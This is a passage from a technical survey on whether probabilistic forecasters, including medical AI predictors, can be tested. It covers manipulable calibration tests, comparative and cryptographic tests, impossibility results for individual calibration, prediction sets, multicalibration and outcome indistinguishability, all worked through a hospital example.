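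Adding a second forecaster changes the problem much more. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, consider an auditor who knows that one of two forecasters is informed and wants to find out which. For each forecaster, the auditor multiplies the probabilities that forecaster gave to the outcomes that happened. The product is the *likelihood* of the record under those forecasts, and the auditor picks the forecaster with the higher likelihood.

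Predictors A and C from the hospital file show how quickly a test can expose an uninformed forecaster. Both are perfectly calibrated, but A gave all 1,000 patients a 0.7 chance of survival, while C gave half of them 0.9 and the other half 0.5.

| C's forecast and the outcome | Patients | A's probability for that outcome | C's probability for it | C's divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, lived | 450 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.286 |
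| 0.9, died | 50 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.333 |
| 0.5, lived | 250 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.714 |
| 0.5, died | 250 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.667 |

Multiplying the last column over all the patients gives

(9/7)⁴⁵⁰ × (1/3)⁵⁰ × (5/7)²⁵⁰ × (5/3)²⁵⁰ ≈ 1.5 × 10⁴⁴.

C's likelihood is about 10⁴⁴ times A's, even though A gave the actual outcome a higher probability than C did for 300 of the patients. The ratio grows by an average of about 11% per patient, so if the patients come in a typical order, it will reach 20 after about 30 of them.

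To see why luck cannot explain this lead, suppose that A is informed and every patient really has an independent 70% chance. For a patient to whom C gives 0.9, the expected ratio of C's probability to A's is then

0.7 × (0.9/0.7) + 0.3 × (0.1/0.3) = 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.

The same calculation gives 1 for any other forecast C might make, so the expected ratio over the whole file is also 1. A quantity that is never negative and has an expected value of 1 has at most a 1 in 10⁴⁴ chance of exceeding 10⁴⁴. If one of the two predictors is informed, it is almost certainly C.

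Al-Najjar and Weinstein proved that this kind of comparison works for any process and any strategy the uninformed forecaster uses. The auditor can calculate in advance how many days the comparison will take. The uninformed forecaster can avoid losing only by giving forecasts close to the true probabilities on all but a limited number of days, and no strategy ensures that she does this.

Sandroni's theorem does not apply here because an informed rival may know something that the weather record alone cannot reveal. Suppose a hidden toss of a fair coin each morning decides whether the chance of rain that day is 90% or 10%. A forecaster who cannot see the coin says 50% every day. Judged alone, she must pass any test that passes a forecaster who gives the true probabilities, because the weather record has the same statistical pattern as if the chance of rain were always 50%. But a rival who sees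 the coin says 90% or 10% accordingly, and after 30 days, the probability that the rival's forecasts gave to the observed weather will typically be about 60,000 times higher than the probability hers gave.

Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, extend calibration in a similar way. In their *cross-calibration* test, the auditor checks the frequencies separately for each combination of forecasts. Where two forecasters give different probabilities, the frequency can match at most one of them. In the hospital file, A gave 0.7 both to the patients to whom C gave 0.9 and to those to whom C gave 0.5. C's forecasts match the frequency in both groups, so A's is 0.2 too low in the first and 0.2 too high in the second. With enough data, an informed forecaster is certain to pass whatever the others forecast. An uninformed one tested alongside her will fail for all processes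 except a topologically small set.

The weakness of both methods is that the auditor may not know whether any predictor is informed. C's win over A shows only that C is better than A. Predictor B, which gave every outcome in the file a probability of 1, beats C by a factor of 10²²¹.

Uninformed forecasters can also cooperate. If two of them always give the same forecast, their likelihoods are equal and cross-calibration reduces to ordinary calibration, which they can pass. In Feinberg and Stewart's stricter version of their test, two uninformed forecasters cannot both pass, except on a topologically small set of weather sequences. But this result assumes that the forecasters do not coordinate their random draws. The stricter test also divides the forecasts into intervals such as 0.2 to 0.3, and it can fail an informed forecaster if the true probability approaches a boundary without reaching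 it.

If a test almost never rejects the true probabilities, several uninformed forecasters can all expect to pass it, whatever the outcomes. This holds even if each draws her forecasts independently and must state the probabilities of all future events in advance. Agreement among forecasters who have all passed such a test is therefore weak evidence that any of them is informed.

### Letting some informed forecasters fail

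Slightly relaxing the strong requirement that an informed forecaster pass *whatever the process* can be enough to stop manipulation. In their paper on strategic manipulation, Olszewski and Sandroni consider an auditor who rules out theories whose forecasts are too close to 50% too often. The auditor passes any other forecaster whose probabilities make the observed outcomes at least K times as likely as a forecast of 50% every day would.

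With K = 20, a forecaster passes if her probabilities make the observed weather at least 20 times as likely as a fair coin does. If the weather really were a series of fair coin tosses, the expected ratio between the two likelihoods would be 1, so she would have at most a 5% chance of passing. This is an average over all possible weather sequences, so whatever strategy she uses, there is at least one sequence on which her chance of passing is 5% or less. But if a forecaster knows that the chance of rain is always 70%, her ratio grows by about 8.6% a day on average and will almost certainly be above 20 after 300 days.

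This test works on a file of fixed length, unlike the tests that use complete theories. Its drawback is that it fails a forecaster who correctly says that the weather is like a coin toss.

Ruling out some processes does not always prevent manipulation. Suppose everyone knows that the process is *exchangeable*, meaning that the order of wet and dry days does not affect their probability. Sandroni and Shmaya show that every finite test that passes the truth for these processes can still be manipulated. A random mixture of exchangeable processes is also exchangeable, so an uninformed forecaster can use such mixtures to hide her ignorance. By contrast, Olszewski and Sandroni's auditor excludes the coin, even though it is a mixture of processes that the auditor allows. Sandroni and Shmaya also find a test for exchangeable processes that cannot be manipulated, but it needs an infinite record.

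Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues (2010), in *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations*, consider only theories whose unknown quantities a forecaster could learn from data, a class that includes most standard statistical models. The forecaster must name a date by which she will have learned enough to make a precise prediction about future frequencies. An informed forecaster can do this and pass the test, which an uninformed one cannot manipulate. No such test exists if the theories are unrestricted.

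*Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* (Stewart, 2009) replaces the coin with the auditor's forecasts. The auditor starts with beliefs about which processes are likely, updates them each day, and writes down the forecast they imply. To pass, the expert must end up with a higher likelihood than the auditor, and her forecasts must stay different enough from the auditor's that the sum of the squared differences grows without limit. Without the second condition, she could gamble on unusual forecasts until her likelihood was higher and then copy the auditor forever.

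According to the auditor's own beliefs, an uninformed forecaster is certain to fail this test. An informed one fails only if the auditor's forecasts approach the true probabilities quickly, and in that case the auditor hardly needs her. That limitation seems acceptable, but the test needs an enormous amount of data. Suppose the auditor forecasts by the rule from Dawid's example, (r + 1)/(n + 2) after r wet days out of n. If the true chance is 70%, the sum of squared differences between this forecast and 0.7 grows without limit, but its expected value after 10,000 days is only about 1.7. An auditor could not tell from such a figure whether the sum would grow without limit.

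### Making the forecaster do hard computations

Sandroni's theorem places no limit on how much computation the uninformed forecaster can do. Fortnow and Vohra (2006), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, showed that limiting this computation changes the result. If the auditor has somewhat more computing time than the forecaster's program, the auditor can run the program in advance and build a weather sequence by choosing, for each day, an outcome to which the program gives a probability of at most one half. The program therefore gives the first 20 days of the sequence a probability of less than one in a million. The auditor fails a forecaster only if this exact sequence occurs and the forecaster gave it a probability below ε. An informed forecaster is unlikely to fail, because a sequence to which she gives such a low probability is unlikely to occur.

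Their more striking test runs very fast but is very hard to cheat. The auditor reads the weather as a string of binary digits, with rain as 1 and dry as 0. The first part of the string represents a number, and the rest a possible list of its prime factors. The auditor fails the forecaster only if the list is correct and she gave that list a probability below ε after seeing the number.

For example, the outcomes on the first 13 days might encode 8,051 in binary, and those on the next 14 days its factors, 97 and 83. A forecaster who cannot factor 8,051 and spreads her probability evenly over all patterns for those 14 days gives the correct pattern a probability of 1 in 16,384. With ε = 0.05, she fails the test. An informed forecaster still passes with a probability of at least 0.95, because she would have given the correct factors a high probability if the process made them likely.

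To be safe on every sequence, an uninformed forecaster must give the correct factors a probability of at least 5% for every number that could come up. Anyone with her program could then factor a number by repeatedly drawing the remaining digits at random with her probabilities, and would get the right answer about once in 20 attempts. Fortnow and Vohra consider such a fast program unlikely to exist, since many commercial codes rely on the difficulty of factoring. The auditor only has to check that the listed factors are prime and multiply them. To be sure of passing another version of the test, which does not depend on factoring, the forecaster must be able to solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time.

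This is a good argument against a fast method of passing every test, but it does not give the auditor a useful test of weather forecasts. Real weather data hardly ever contain a number followed by its prime factors, so almost every forecaster would pass. Fortnow and Vohra conclude that Sandroni's theorem "has little relevance to the testing of practical forecasting algorithms". That conclusion is too strong for calibration tests, because Foster and Vohra's procedure needs only two running totals and a random draw. *Can theories be tested?*, a later paper by Chung, Lui and Pass, uses tools from cryptography to study when a test can pass informed forecasters while giving uninformed ones only a small chance of passing.

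### How far the theorems reach a trained AI system

The forecaster in these theorems chooses her forecasts in order to pass. She knows the test, usually sees each outcome before making the next forecast, and randomizes her forecasts. A typical medical program does none of this. Its developers fit it to past patients, and it then gives the same probability whenever it receives the same description. The theorems therefore do not imply that such a program would pass if it had learned nothing useful about survival. It might well fail even a simple calibration test at a new hospital.

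How strongly a pass suggests that a system is informed depends on how the system produced its forecasts. Suppose that half of the systems an auditor sees are informed and that these pass 95% of the time. If the uninformed ones don't try to game the test and pass 10% of the time, a system that passes has a 90% chance of being informed. If half of the uninformed ones have a strategy that passes 95% of the time, that chance falls to 64%. If all of them do, it falls to 50%, the same as before the test. The record of forecasts and outcomes is the same in each case, so the auditor has to know something about how the developers built the system to choose between these figures.

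This matters even if a developer doesn't intend to cheat. A company may train many versions of a model and release the one that scores best on a well-known measure such as ECE. It may also keep adjusting the model's probabilities to match recent frequencies, which can make the model calibrated without adding any information about individual patients. Olszewski and Sandroni note that the forecaster doesn't need to see the test in advance if she correctly anticipates it, and a standard measure is easy to anticipate.

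Keeping the test secret gives the auditor some protection. In a small example from the paper on strategic manipulation, the forecaster gives probabilities for the four possible weather sequences over two days. The auditor picks one sequence and fails her only if it occurs and she gave it a probability below 5/8. If she knows which one, she can give it a probability of 1 and never fail. If she doesn't know, she can't guard against all four, because she can give at most one of them a probability of 5/8 or more. However she chooses her probabilities, there is a sequence for which her chance of passing is at most 1/4 if the auditor picked it and it occurs.

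But secrecy is less useful if she can guess how the auditor chooses. If the auditor picks one of the four at random, she can give each sequence a probability of 1/4 and will fail only a quarter of the time. An informed forecaster would fail just as often if all four sequences really were equally likely.

The likelihood comparison is more robust, because designing a program for the test does not help if the program has no information to add. If every patient has an independent 70% chance of survival, no strategy for making forecasts in advance has more than a 5% chance of beating A's likelihood by a factor of 20. An auditor can therefore always use a simple predictor like A as a baseline, even if nobody believes that A is informed. A system that beats A by a factor of 10⁴⁴ must have had information about the patients that A lacked, even if its developers knew about the test.

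## Why the probability for a single case cannot be verified, 2012 to 2023

Predictor C's large lead over predictor A does not show that 0.9 was the right probability for any one patient at the hospital. A patient whom the program describes in enough detail appears in the file only once, and she either lived or died. If she died after a forecast of 0.9, she may have been unlucky, or the forecast may have been too high. Several theorems show that pooling thousands of such patients cannot settle the question unless descriptions repeat or the auditor assumes something about the patients that the file cannot confirm.

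### What a probability for one person could mean

It is not obvious what the right probability for one patient would be, let alone how to check it. In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) divides the main interpretations of probability into two kinds. Some treat a probability as a property of a group, such as the share of similar patients who live. Others attach it to the single event, for example as the odds at which a particular person would bet, or as a physical tendency of the situation to produce the outcome. Two people who know different things can bet at different odds without either being mistaken. Dawid finds little guidance on how to measure a physical tendency except through frequencies in groups.

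To estimate the risk that a man will die within a year, insurers and doctors mostly use the death rate among people who match him in age, sex, smoking and a few other characteristics. The estimate depends on which characteristics they choose, a difficulty known as the *reference class problem*. Suppose that 70% of all patients in a hospital survive, 80% of those under 60, and 55% of those with a large tumour. A woman of 50 with a large tumour belongs to all three groups. The group of patients under 60 with large tumours seems more relevant to her than any of these, but it is smaller.

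Even with plentiful data, narrowing the group doesn't always give a single probability. In another of Dawid's examples, a student called Karl is about to take a statistics exam. His risk of failing could be estimated from the share of his other exams that he fails or from the share of other students who fail statistics. Both estimates are reasonable uses of relevant data, but they will usually differ, and neither group contains the other. The problem is familiar in medicine. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (Stern, 2010) reports that valid models using different risk factors can give the same person very different risks.

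Dawid uses "deep" risk to mean the limit, if there is one, that the frequency approaches as the description of a case becomes more complete. He sees little evidence that such a limit exists, and evidence would be hard to collect because fewer cases match a more complete description. Even for a coin toss, someone who knew enough about the thumb, the air and the table might be able to predict the result, and the deep probability of heads would then be 0 or 1.

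Dawid has more success when he starts from the forecasts and holds the information fixed. If two forecasters use the same information, and both are calibrated on every set of cases that anyone could pick out with it, the differences between their forecasts must shrink to zero as the record grows. In this sense the information determines the probabilities, but only in the long run. It doesn't determine the probability for any one patient, because changing the forecasts for any finite number of patients would not affect the result. The right probability also depends on which information is used. It could be 0.7 given a patient's age and tumour, and 0.9 given a genetic test as well.

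Dawid concludes that objective individual risks do not exist, and he would rather have his own forecasts judged by their record over many cases. The theorems that follow apply even if he is wrong, because they assume that every patient has a true probability given her description and concern only whether data can confirm it.

### Deciding every outcome in advance

The clearest of these theorems is Proposition 1 of *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (Zhao, Ma and Ermon, 2020). It concerns forecasts that give a full probability distribution for a numerical outcome, such as a patient's blood pressure after treatment. For each patient, u is the probability that the forecast gave to values at or below the actual outcome. If the forecast is the true distribution, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the outcome is below the stated median half the time, for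 instance. The forecaster's error for a patient is the area between the cumulative curves of u's actual distribution and this uniform distribution. A forecaster is (ε, δ)-individually calibrated if the error is at most ε for at least a fraction 1 − δ of patients.

The forecaster in the proposition is deterministic, which here means that it always returns the same forecast for the same description. A verifier is any procedure that takes the forecaster and a file of n cases with their outcomes, and answers yes or no. The cases are independent draws from a distribution F in which every single description has probability zero, so that no description will occur twice. The proposition then says:

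If the verifier says yes to the forecaster with probability κ > 0 under F, there is another distribution F′ under which

- the forecaster is not (ε, δ)-individually calibrated for any ε < 1/4 and δ < 1, and
- the verifier says yes with probability at least κ.

Under F′ the forecaster is wrong about everyone. The outcome for each description is fixed, so u is a single number, and the area between the curves is u²/2 + (1 − u)²/2. This area is smallest at u = 1/2, where it equals 1/4.

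The proof is easiest to follow with yes-or-no outcomes and predictor A, which gives every patient a 0.7 probability of living. In the first of two imagined worlds, every patient has an independent 70% chance of living, so A is exactly right. In the second, before any patient arrives, someone lists an outcome for every possible patient description by drawing a ball from an urn with seven white balls and three black, replacing the ball each time. A patient lives if the ball drawn for her description was white and dies if it was black. Her individual probability of living is therefore 1 or 0, and A is off by 0.3 or 0.7 for every patient.

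The auditor collects records of 1,000 patients, all with different descriptions. In both worlds, their outcomes are 1,000 independent draws with a 70% chance of survival, but in the second world the draws took place earlier. Nothing in the file depends on when they took place. A particular file with 700 survivors has probability 0.7⁷⁰⁰ × 0.3³⁰⁰ in either world, if the second is averaged over all the lists that the urn might have produced.

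The verifier therefore accepts A equally often in both worlds, again on average over the lists. Since that average is κ, at least one list must make it accept with probability κ or more, and that list supplies F′. Suppose, for example, that the verifier accepts A if between 660 and 740 of the 1,000 patients live. It accepts about 99.5% of the time when every patient has a 70% chance of living, and just as often when the outcomes come from a long list on which 70% of the entries are "lives". A verifier that looked at subgroups or used a neural network would do no better, because the argument holds however the verifier works.

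The proposition limits only what the auditor can accept. If 500 of the 1,000 patients had lived, the auditor could safely reject A. A rival who had seen the list could also show that A's probabilities were wrong, as predictor B did earlier by getting every outcome right. But the auditor cannot establish that there is no list. The proposition does not make such a list likely, and most people would find it a bizarre explanation of illness. Still, an auditor who dismisses it is relying on a view about medicine rather than on the file.

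Developers face the same limit. Zhao and colleagues point out that no training method can guarantee that a deterministic forecaster is individually calibrated, because the guarantee would then be a way to verify individual calibration, which is impossible from outcomes alone.

Liu, Cai and Li (2023), in *Distribution-Free Model-Agnostic Regression Calibration via Nonparametric Methods*, object that the proof uses a measure of error that makes sense only for continuously varying outcomes, but applies it to outcomes that do not vary at all. Zhao and colleagues give a reasonable answer in their appendix, which is that the outcomes in F′ could vary very slightly around their fixed values. The problem doesn't arise for yes-or-no outcomes, because the error is the gap between the stated probability and the true one.

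Gao, Parameswaran and Peng (2017), in *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting*, had already proved that, for yes-or-no outcomes, no procedure can reliably tell exactly right forecasts from badly wrong ones if every description is rare enough. Such a procedure would have to accept with a probability above 2/3 if every forecast is exactly right, and below 1/3 if the average error is more than B/2, where B is the average of p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. For predictor A, B is 0.3, so "badly wrong" means off by more than 0.15 on average. "Rare enough" means that every description has a probability below 1/(10n²), where n is the number of patients. With 1,000 patients, that is less than one in ten million, which keeps the chance of any repeated description in the file below 5%. The result holds even if the auditor knows exactly how common each description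 is.

This result does not apply to calibration, which Gao and colleagues show an auditor can check with enough data. In one example, they generated artificial documents by a known random process, so they could compute the true probability that each document belonged to a given topic. Logistic regression, a standard statistical model, was almost perfectly calibrated on these documents, but its individual probabilities were far from the true ones.

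### Asking for a range instead of a number

An auditor might accept something less precise, such as a range that is very likely to contain the truth. Statisticians working on prediction sets had met the same obstacle here some years earlier. A prediction set is a range of values, or a list of possible outcomes, that should contain the actual outcome with a stated probability such as 95%. A family of methods called *conformal prediction* achieves this on average over patients, assuming only that the order of the cases doesn't matter.

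Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* why a patient may want more than a guarantee that holds on average across patients. Suppose a doctor gives each patient a range for how much her blood pressure will fall, and 95% of these ranges are right. They could still all be wrong for patients under 25, if they are right often enough for older ones. The patient would like a 95% chance that her range is right given her own characteristics.

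Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proved that a method is useless if its predictions are guaranteed to include the true outcome 95% of the time for almost every description, whatever distribution the patients come from. For a description that has no chance of recurring, such a method must predict an infinitely long range at least 95% of the time when the outcome is a number. When the outcome is survival or death, its list must include "lives" at least 95% of the time and "dies" at least 95% of the time, so it contains on average at least 1.9 of the two possible outcomes. Vovk adapted the result from a lemma of Lei and Wasserman, and *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) derives it again by treating prediction sets as statistical tests.

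Barber and colleagues tried a compromise, in which the stated ranges must be right 95% of the time within every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. A crude way to achieve this is to make the ranges wide enough to be right 99.5% of the time overall. Even if all the errors then fell on one group with 10% of the patients, only 5% of that group would get a wrong range. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can make the ranges much narrower than this, because "every group" includes groups that nobody could name beforehand, such as a tenth of the patients whose outcomes all happen to be unusual. If the auditor lists a limited collection of groups in advance, such as men under 25, useful ranges become possible again. Multicalibration applies the same restriction to probabilities.

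These results are about ranges for outcomes. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) studies ranges for the individual probability itself, and the list of fixed outcomes shows why they must be wide. Suppose a method's ranges are guaranteed to include the individual probability 90% of the time, whatever the distribution. If the list fixes every outcome, a patient's individual probability is her outcome, 0 or 1, so the range must include her outcome 90% of the time. The file looks the same if every patient instead has a 70% chance of living, so the range must include her outcome 90% of the time in that case too. But nobody can then tell beforehand who will live, so the range must include 1 for at least 86% of patients and 0 for at least 67%.

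In this example, Barber's formula gives a shortest possible average length of 0.83, however many patients the auditor has. Someone who looked at no data could also keep the promise, with an average length of 0.9, by reporting the full range from 0 to 1 for nine patients in ten and an empty range for the tenth.

### Patients who share a description

All these theorems depend on patient descriptions not repeating. If there are only a few kinds of patient, the auditor can count how many of each kind live. In that case, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives valid ranges for the individual probability, and their length shrinks towards zero as the file grows.

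A few repeated descriptions can be enough to show that the description does not fix the outcome. If a list fixes the outcome for each description in advance, two patients with the same description must have the same outcome, so a single pair with different outcomes rules out such a list. If each patient has an independent 70% chance, a pair's outcomes will differ 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). With 1,000 patients and 100,000 equally common descriptions, the auditor can expect about five matching pairs. If the 70% is real, there is only about a 7% chance that none of five pairs will differ in outcome.

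Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, worked out how many repeats the auditor needs. With n patients and M equally common descriptions, ranges for the individual probability can become narrow only if M is much smaller than n². Their smallest possible width then scales as M^(1/4)/n^(1/2). Ignoring constant factors, 1,000 patients give a width of about 0.1 for 100 descriptions and 0.3 for 10,000. In the second case, the auditor has never seen most of the descriptions. To get narrow ranges for these too, the auditor has to start from a good guess at the probabilities and check it using patients who share a description.

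This is encouraging for short descriptions but not for long ones. Twenty yes-or-no questions allow just over a million descriptions, about the square of 1,000, and a genome allows vastly more. Some combinations of answers are much more common than others, so the number that matters in practice may be smaller. Lee and Barber count only the descriptions needed to cover most patients.

An auditor can always create repeated cases by ignoring details until patients match, but this changes the question. The frequency among patients with the same age and tumour size is the right probability given only those two facts, which is Dawid's relative kind of probability. It could be 0.7 even if an ignored detail, such as a gene, decided every outcome.

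### Assuming that similar patients have similar chances

The auditor could also use patients who are nearly alike. This works if the true probabilities are smooth, meaning that a small change in a patient's description can change the probability only slightly. The list of fixed outcomes can give opposite outcomes to two almost identical patients, so it can't be the list of true probabilities if those are smooth.

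Liu and colleagues apply this assumption to numerical outcomes. Their method starts with an existing prediction for each patient and uses the errors for other patients within a certain distance to estimate, for example, the level that this patient's error has a 90% chance of staying below. They assume that this level differs between two patients by at most a constant times the distance between their descriptions. Under this assumption and some milder conditions, the estimates approach the true values for individual patients, which is individual calibration in the limit.

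How fast the estimates improve depends heavily on d, the number of features in the description. The average squared error shrinks like n^(−2/(d+2)), and Liu and colleagues prove that no method can do better in general. To cut the error to a tenth, the auditor needs 100 times as many patients with two features, and 100 billion times as many with twenty. Subtracting a good prediction first can make the remaining errors smoother, which reduces the number of patients needed but doesn't change this rate. Without any smoothness assumption, the estimates can improve arbitrarily slowly.

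The auditor cannot confirm the smoothness assumption from the file either. Doing so would distinguish the world with the list from the world where everyone has a 70% chance, which the proof shows is impossible without repeats. Smoothness is often plausible, since one more point of blood pressure is unlikely to turn certain survival into certain death. It is less plausible for genes, where a single mutation can greatly change a person's risk. Whether to accept the assumption is a medical question, and an auditor who relies on it should disclose that in the report.

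### Forecasts that include a random draw

Zhao and colleagues' proposition applies only to deterministic forecasters, so they propose a randomised one to avoid it. Their forecaster draws a number r between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and bases its forecast on both r and the description. For a given patient, u therefore varies with r as well as with the outcome. Individual calibration requires u to be uniform for each patient, taking into account the chance in both r and the outcome.

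The auditor can check a sufficient condition for this, that u is close to r for almost every patient, because it involves only the forecast, the single outcome and the number the forecaster drew. With 1,000 patients, there is at most a 5% chance that the observed share of failures will exceed the true share by more than four percentage points. This is consistent with the impossibility result because the forecaster supplies the randomness and the auditor can see it. The auditor still learns nothing about how much each patient's outcome might have varied.

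A forecaster can meet the definition without knowing anything. In a version of a construction from the appendix of Zhao and colleagues' paper, the forecaster draws a number z from a standard bell curve and predicts that the patient's blood pressure will fall by an amount centred on 1,000 × z, with a standard deviation of 1,000. Suppose the pressure falls by 12 points. If z is 0.5, the forecast is centred on 500 and gives a probability of 0.31 to a fall of 12 points or less. If z is −1, the forecast is centred on −1,000 and the probability is 0.84. Over many draws, these probabilities spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as they would for any realistic change in blood pressure. The forecaster is therefore very nearly individually calibrated for every patient, even though its forecasts are worthless because they use no information about the patient.

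To prevent this, Zhao and colleagues also reward forecasts that concentrate around the actual outcome. In their experiments on crime rates in American communities, putting more weight on individual calibration generally improved calibration for the worst-served groups but made forecasts vaguer. They also simulated a bank that approves customers by their predicted creditworthiness. The bank did worse with randomised forecasts than with ordinary ones when customers applied at random, but better when customers applied only if they expected to profit from its mistakes, so randomising can help against people who exploit predictable errors. Zhao and colleagues say that randomising works best when the outcome is almost determined and the uncertainty comes from the forecaster's ignorance. They leave yes-or-no outcomes such as survival for future work.

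The guarantee is weak for an individual patient. It means that if the forecaster repeatedly drew forecasts for her, they would be too high about as often as too low. She receives only one draw, and the guarantee would no longer hold if she averaged many of them to get a steadier answer.

### Paying for wrong forecasts

Zhao and Ermon (2021), in *Right Decisions from Wrong Predictions*, give up on verifying the individual probability and try to protect the person who relies on it. In their example, Alice is considering a medical product that is worth $10 to her if it works and costs her $2 if it doesn't. The forecaster gives it a 50% chance of working, so she expects to gain $4, but she cannot tell whether the 50% is right for her. She therefore offers to bet the forecaster $6 that the product will fail. The bet is fair at 50%, so a forecaster that believes its forecast should accept.

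| Result | From the product | From the bet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| It works | $10 | −$6 | $4 |
| It fails | −$2 | $6 | $4 |

Alice gets $4 either way, which is what she expected based on the forecast. The same method works for any forecast p and any pair of payoffs. She sets the stake equal to the difference between her two payoffs, here $12, and pays the forecaster $12 × (1 − p) if the product works or receives $12 × p if it fails. With a forecast of 0.7, she would get $6.40 either way.

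If the product's true chance of working for Alice is only 10%, the forecaster loses $4.80 on average by betting with her. It can afford this if it gains as much from other customers, so its probabilities need to be right only on average over all the bets. The danger is that customers may have information the forecaster lacks. Someone who is certain the product will fail can take the bet just to collect $6.

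Zhao and Ermon address this by letting the forecaster adjust its later forecasts to its past gains and losses, and state a margin of error with each one. They prove that its average loss per bet approaches zero, even against customers who try to exploit it. The margin works like an insurance premium. If the forecaster says 50% plus or minus 10 points, Alice pays an extra $1.20 and is sure of only $2.80, which is what she would expect at a 40% chance. If the forecaster loses heavily to well-informed customers, the margin grows and everyone else's guarantee gets worse. In a simulation with real flight-delay data, the scheme helped cautious passengers choose flights and raised the airline's revenue.

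The insurance doesn't make the 50% forecast any more likely to be right. If the true chance is 90%, Alice's expected payoff without the bet was $8.80, and by betting she gave up more than half of it. The scheme also works only if money can compensate for the loss and the forecaster gets the results soon enough to adjust, as with a delayed flight. A forecast of five-year survival meets neither condition, because money can't compensate for a death and the results can take five years to arrive.

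## Predictions that no test in a chosen set can refute, 2018 to 2022

An auditor who cannot confirm the probability for a single patient can still require more than calibration over the whole hospital. For example, the auditor can choose a large collection of groups or tests in advance and require the predictor to pass on all of them. Developers can build such predictors from outcome data alone. But the probabilities may still be wrong for every patient, and an auditor limited to the chosen tests will not detect the errors.

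### Calibration in many groups at once

Suppose predictor C gave 0.9 to the 500 patients with small tumours and 0.5 to the 500 with large ones. C is right on average in both groups. Predictor A, which gives everyone 0.7, is calibrated over all 1,000 patients but off by 0.2 in each group.

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes how forecasts like A's can do harm. In its example, the members of a community are, on average, unlikely to repay a loan. A lender can earn more by studying its other customers, so it gives every member of this community the same low probability of repaying. If that probability equals the community's average repayment rate, the forecasts are calibrated there, but the lender turns away all the members who would have repaid.

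Their remedy is *multicalibration*, which is calibration within every group of a chosen collection at once. For every group S in the collection and every value v that the predictor returns,

E[ y | p(x) = v and x is in S ] ≈ v.

Here "≈" means within a margin α, such as 0.05. The predictor may miss this margin for up to a fraction α of each group, because some forecasts are too rare within a group to check against outcomes. Otherwise the margin applies to every *slice*, meaning the members of a group who receive the same forecast. If errors in small slices counted for less, a predictor could meet the requirement despite large errors by spreading its forecasts over thousands of values.

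The auditor has to choose groups that somebody could have identified beforehand. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine forecasts, made a year ahead, for ten winter days in two cities. The chance of rain is 0.8 each day in the first city and 0.2 in the second, and it then rains on eight days in the first and two in the second. Forecasts made that early could hardly have been better. But the mayor of the rainy city complains that its two sunny days were just as sunny as the other city's eight, yet were given a much higher chance of rain. Nobody could have identified the mayor's group, the days that turned out sunny, until the weather was known.

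Multicalibration uses groups that a simple computation can pick out from the patients' descriptions. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, for example, there are 77,520 groups defined by four attributes, such as women over 60 who smoke and have a large tumour. Each patient belongs to 4,845 of them. If an auditor kept adding groups until each patient had one of her own, multicalibration would be the same as individual calibration, which nobody can learn or verify from a file of descriptions and outcomes.

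Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that a developer can make any existing predictor multicalibrated without losing much accuracy. Any increase in its average squared distance from the true probabilities is less than 6α, and if the change alters the forecasts substantially, they become more accurate. According to Gopalan and Hu, later work found that multicalibration for a rich collection of groups makes a predictor competitive with a class of other predictors under many measures of loss, so the same rain forecasts can serve both someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella and someone planning an outdoor party.

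### Telling real outcomes from simulated ones

Dwork and colleagues start from tests instead of groups. Take a patient's description and replace her real outcome with a random draw, in which she lives with the probability that the predictor gave her. With predictor A, every simulated patient has a 70% chance of living. A *distinguisher* is a procedure that receives a record with either the real or the simulated outcome, and accepts or rejects it. Write T for the distinguisher, x for the description, y for the real outcome and ỹ for the simulated one. A predictor satisfies *outcome indistinguishability* (OI) for a chosen set of distinguishers and a tolerance ε if, for every T in the set,

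| Pr[ T accepts (x, y) ] − Pr[ T accepts (x, ỹ) ] | ≤ ε.

The probabilities refer to a patient drawn at random from the population. If the condition holds, people who have only these tests can treat the predictor's probabilities as the true ones, and the outcomes will differ from what those probabilities predict by at most ε on each test.

One distinguisher accepts a record if the patient had a small tumour and lived. Half the patients had small tumours and 90% of those lived, so it accepts 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% of the real records. When the outcomes come from A, it accepts only 0.5 × 0.7 = 35%.

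| The test accepts a patient who | Real outcomes | Simulated from A | Simulated from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| lived | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| had a small tumour and lived | 45% | 35% | 45% |
| had a large tumour and lived | 25% | 35% | 25% |

If A's probabilities were right, the share of accepted records in a file of 1,000 would have a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. The observed share is ten points higher than A's probabilities imply, so the auditor can reject A with confidence. None of the three tests gives any reason to reject C.

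A predictor passes a distinguisher when its simulated share matches the share for real outcomes, so a higher share is not necessarily better. A predictor that gave 1 to every patient with a small tumour would raise the simulated share in the second row to 50%, which would also reveal that its probabilities were wrong. Having to match real outcomes also makes a pass more informative than it was for the weather forecaster in Sandroni's theorem, who could adjust each forecast to the outcomes so far. A medical program that gives a fixed probability for each description, and is then checked on new patients, cannot reliably match both 45% and 25% unless its developers had information about the two groups.

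The definition above is for events that either happen or do not. In *Beyond Bernoulli*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2022) extended it to outcomes with many possible values, where its relationship with multicalibration is more complicated.

### Tests with and without the stated probabilities

Each of Dwork and colleagues' degrees of access gives its own level of OI. At the lowest level, a test uses only the description and the outcome, and at the next it also uses the stated probability. (Free queries and access to the code allow stronger tests still.)

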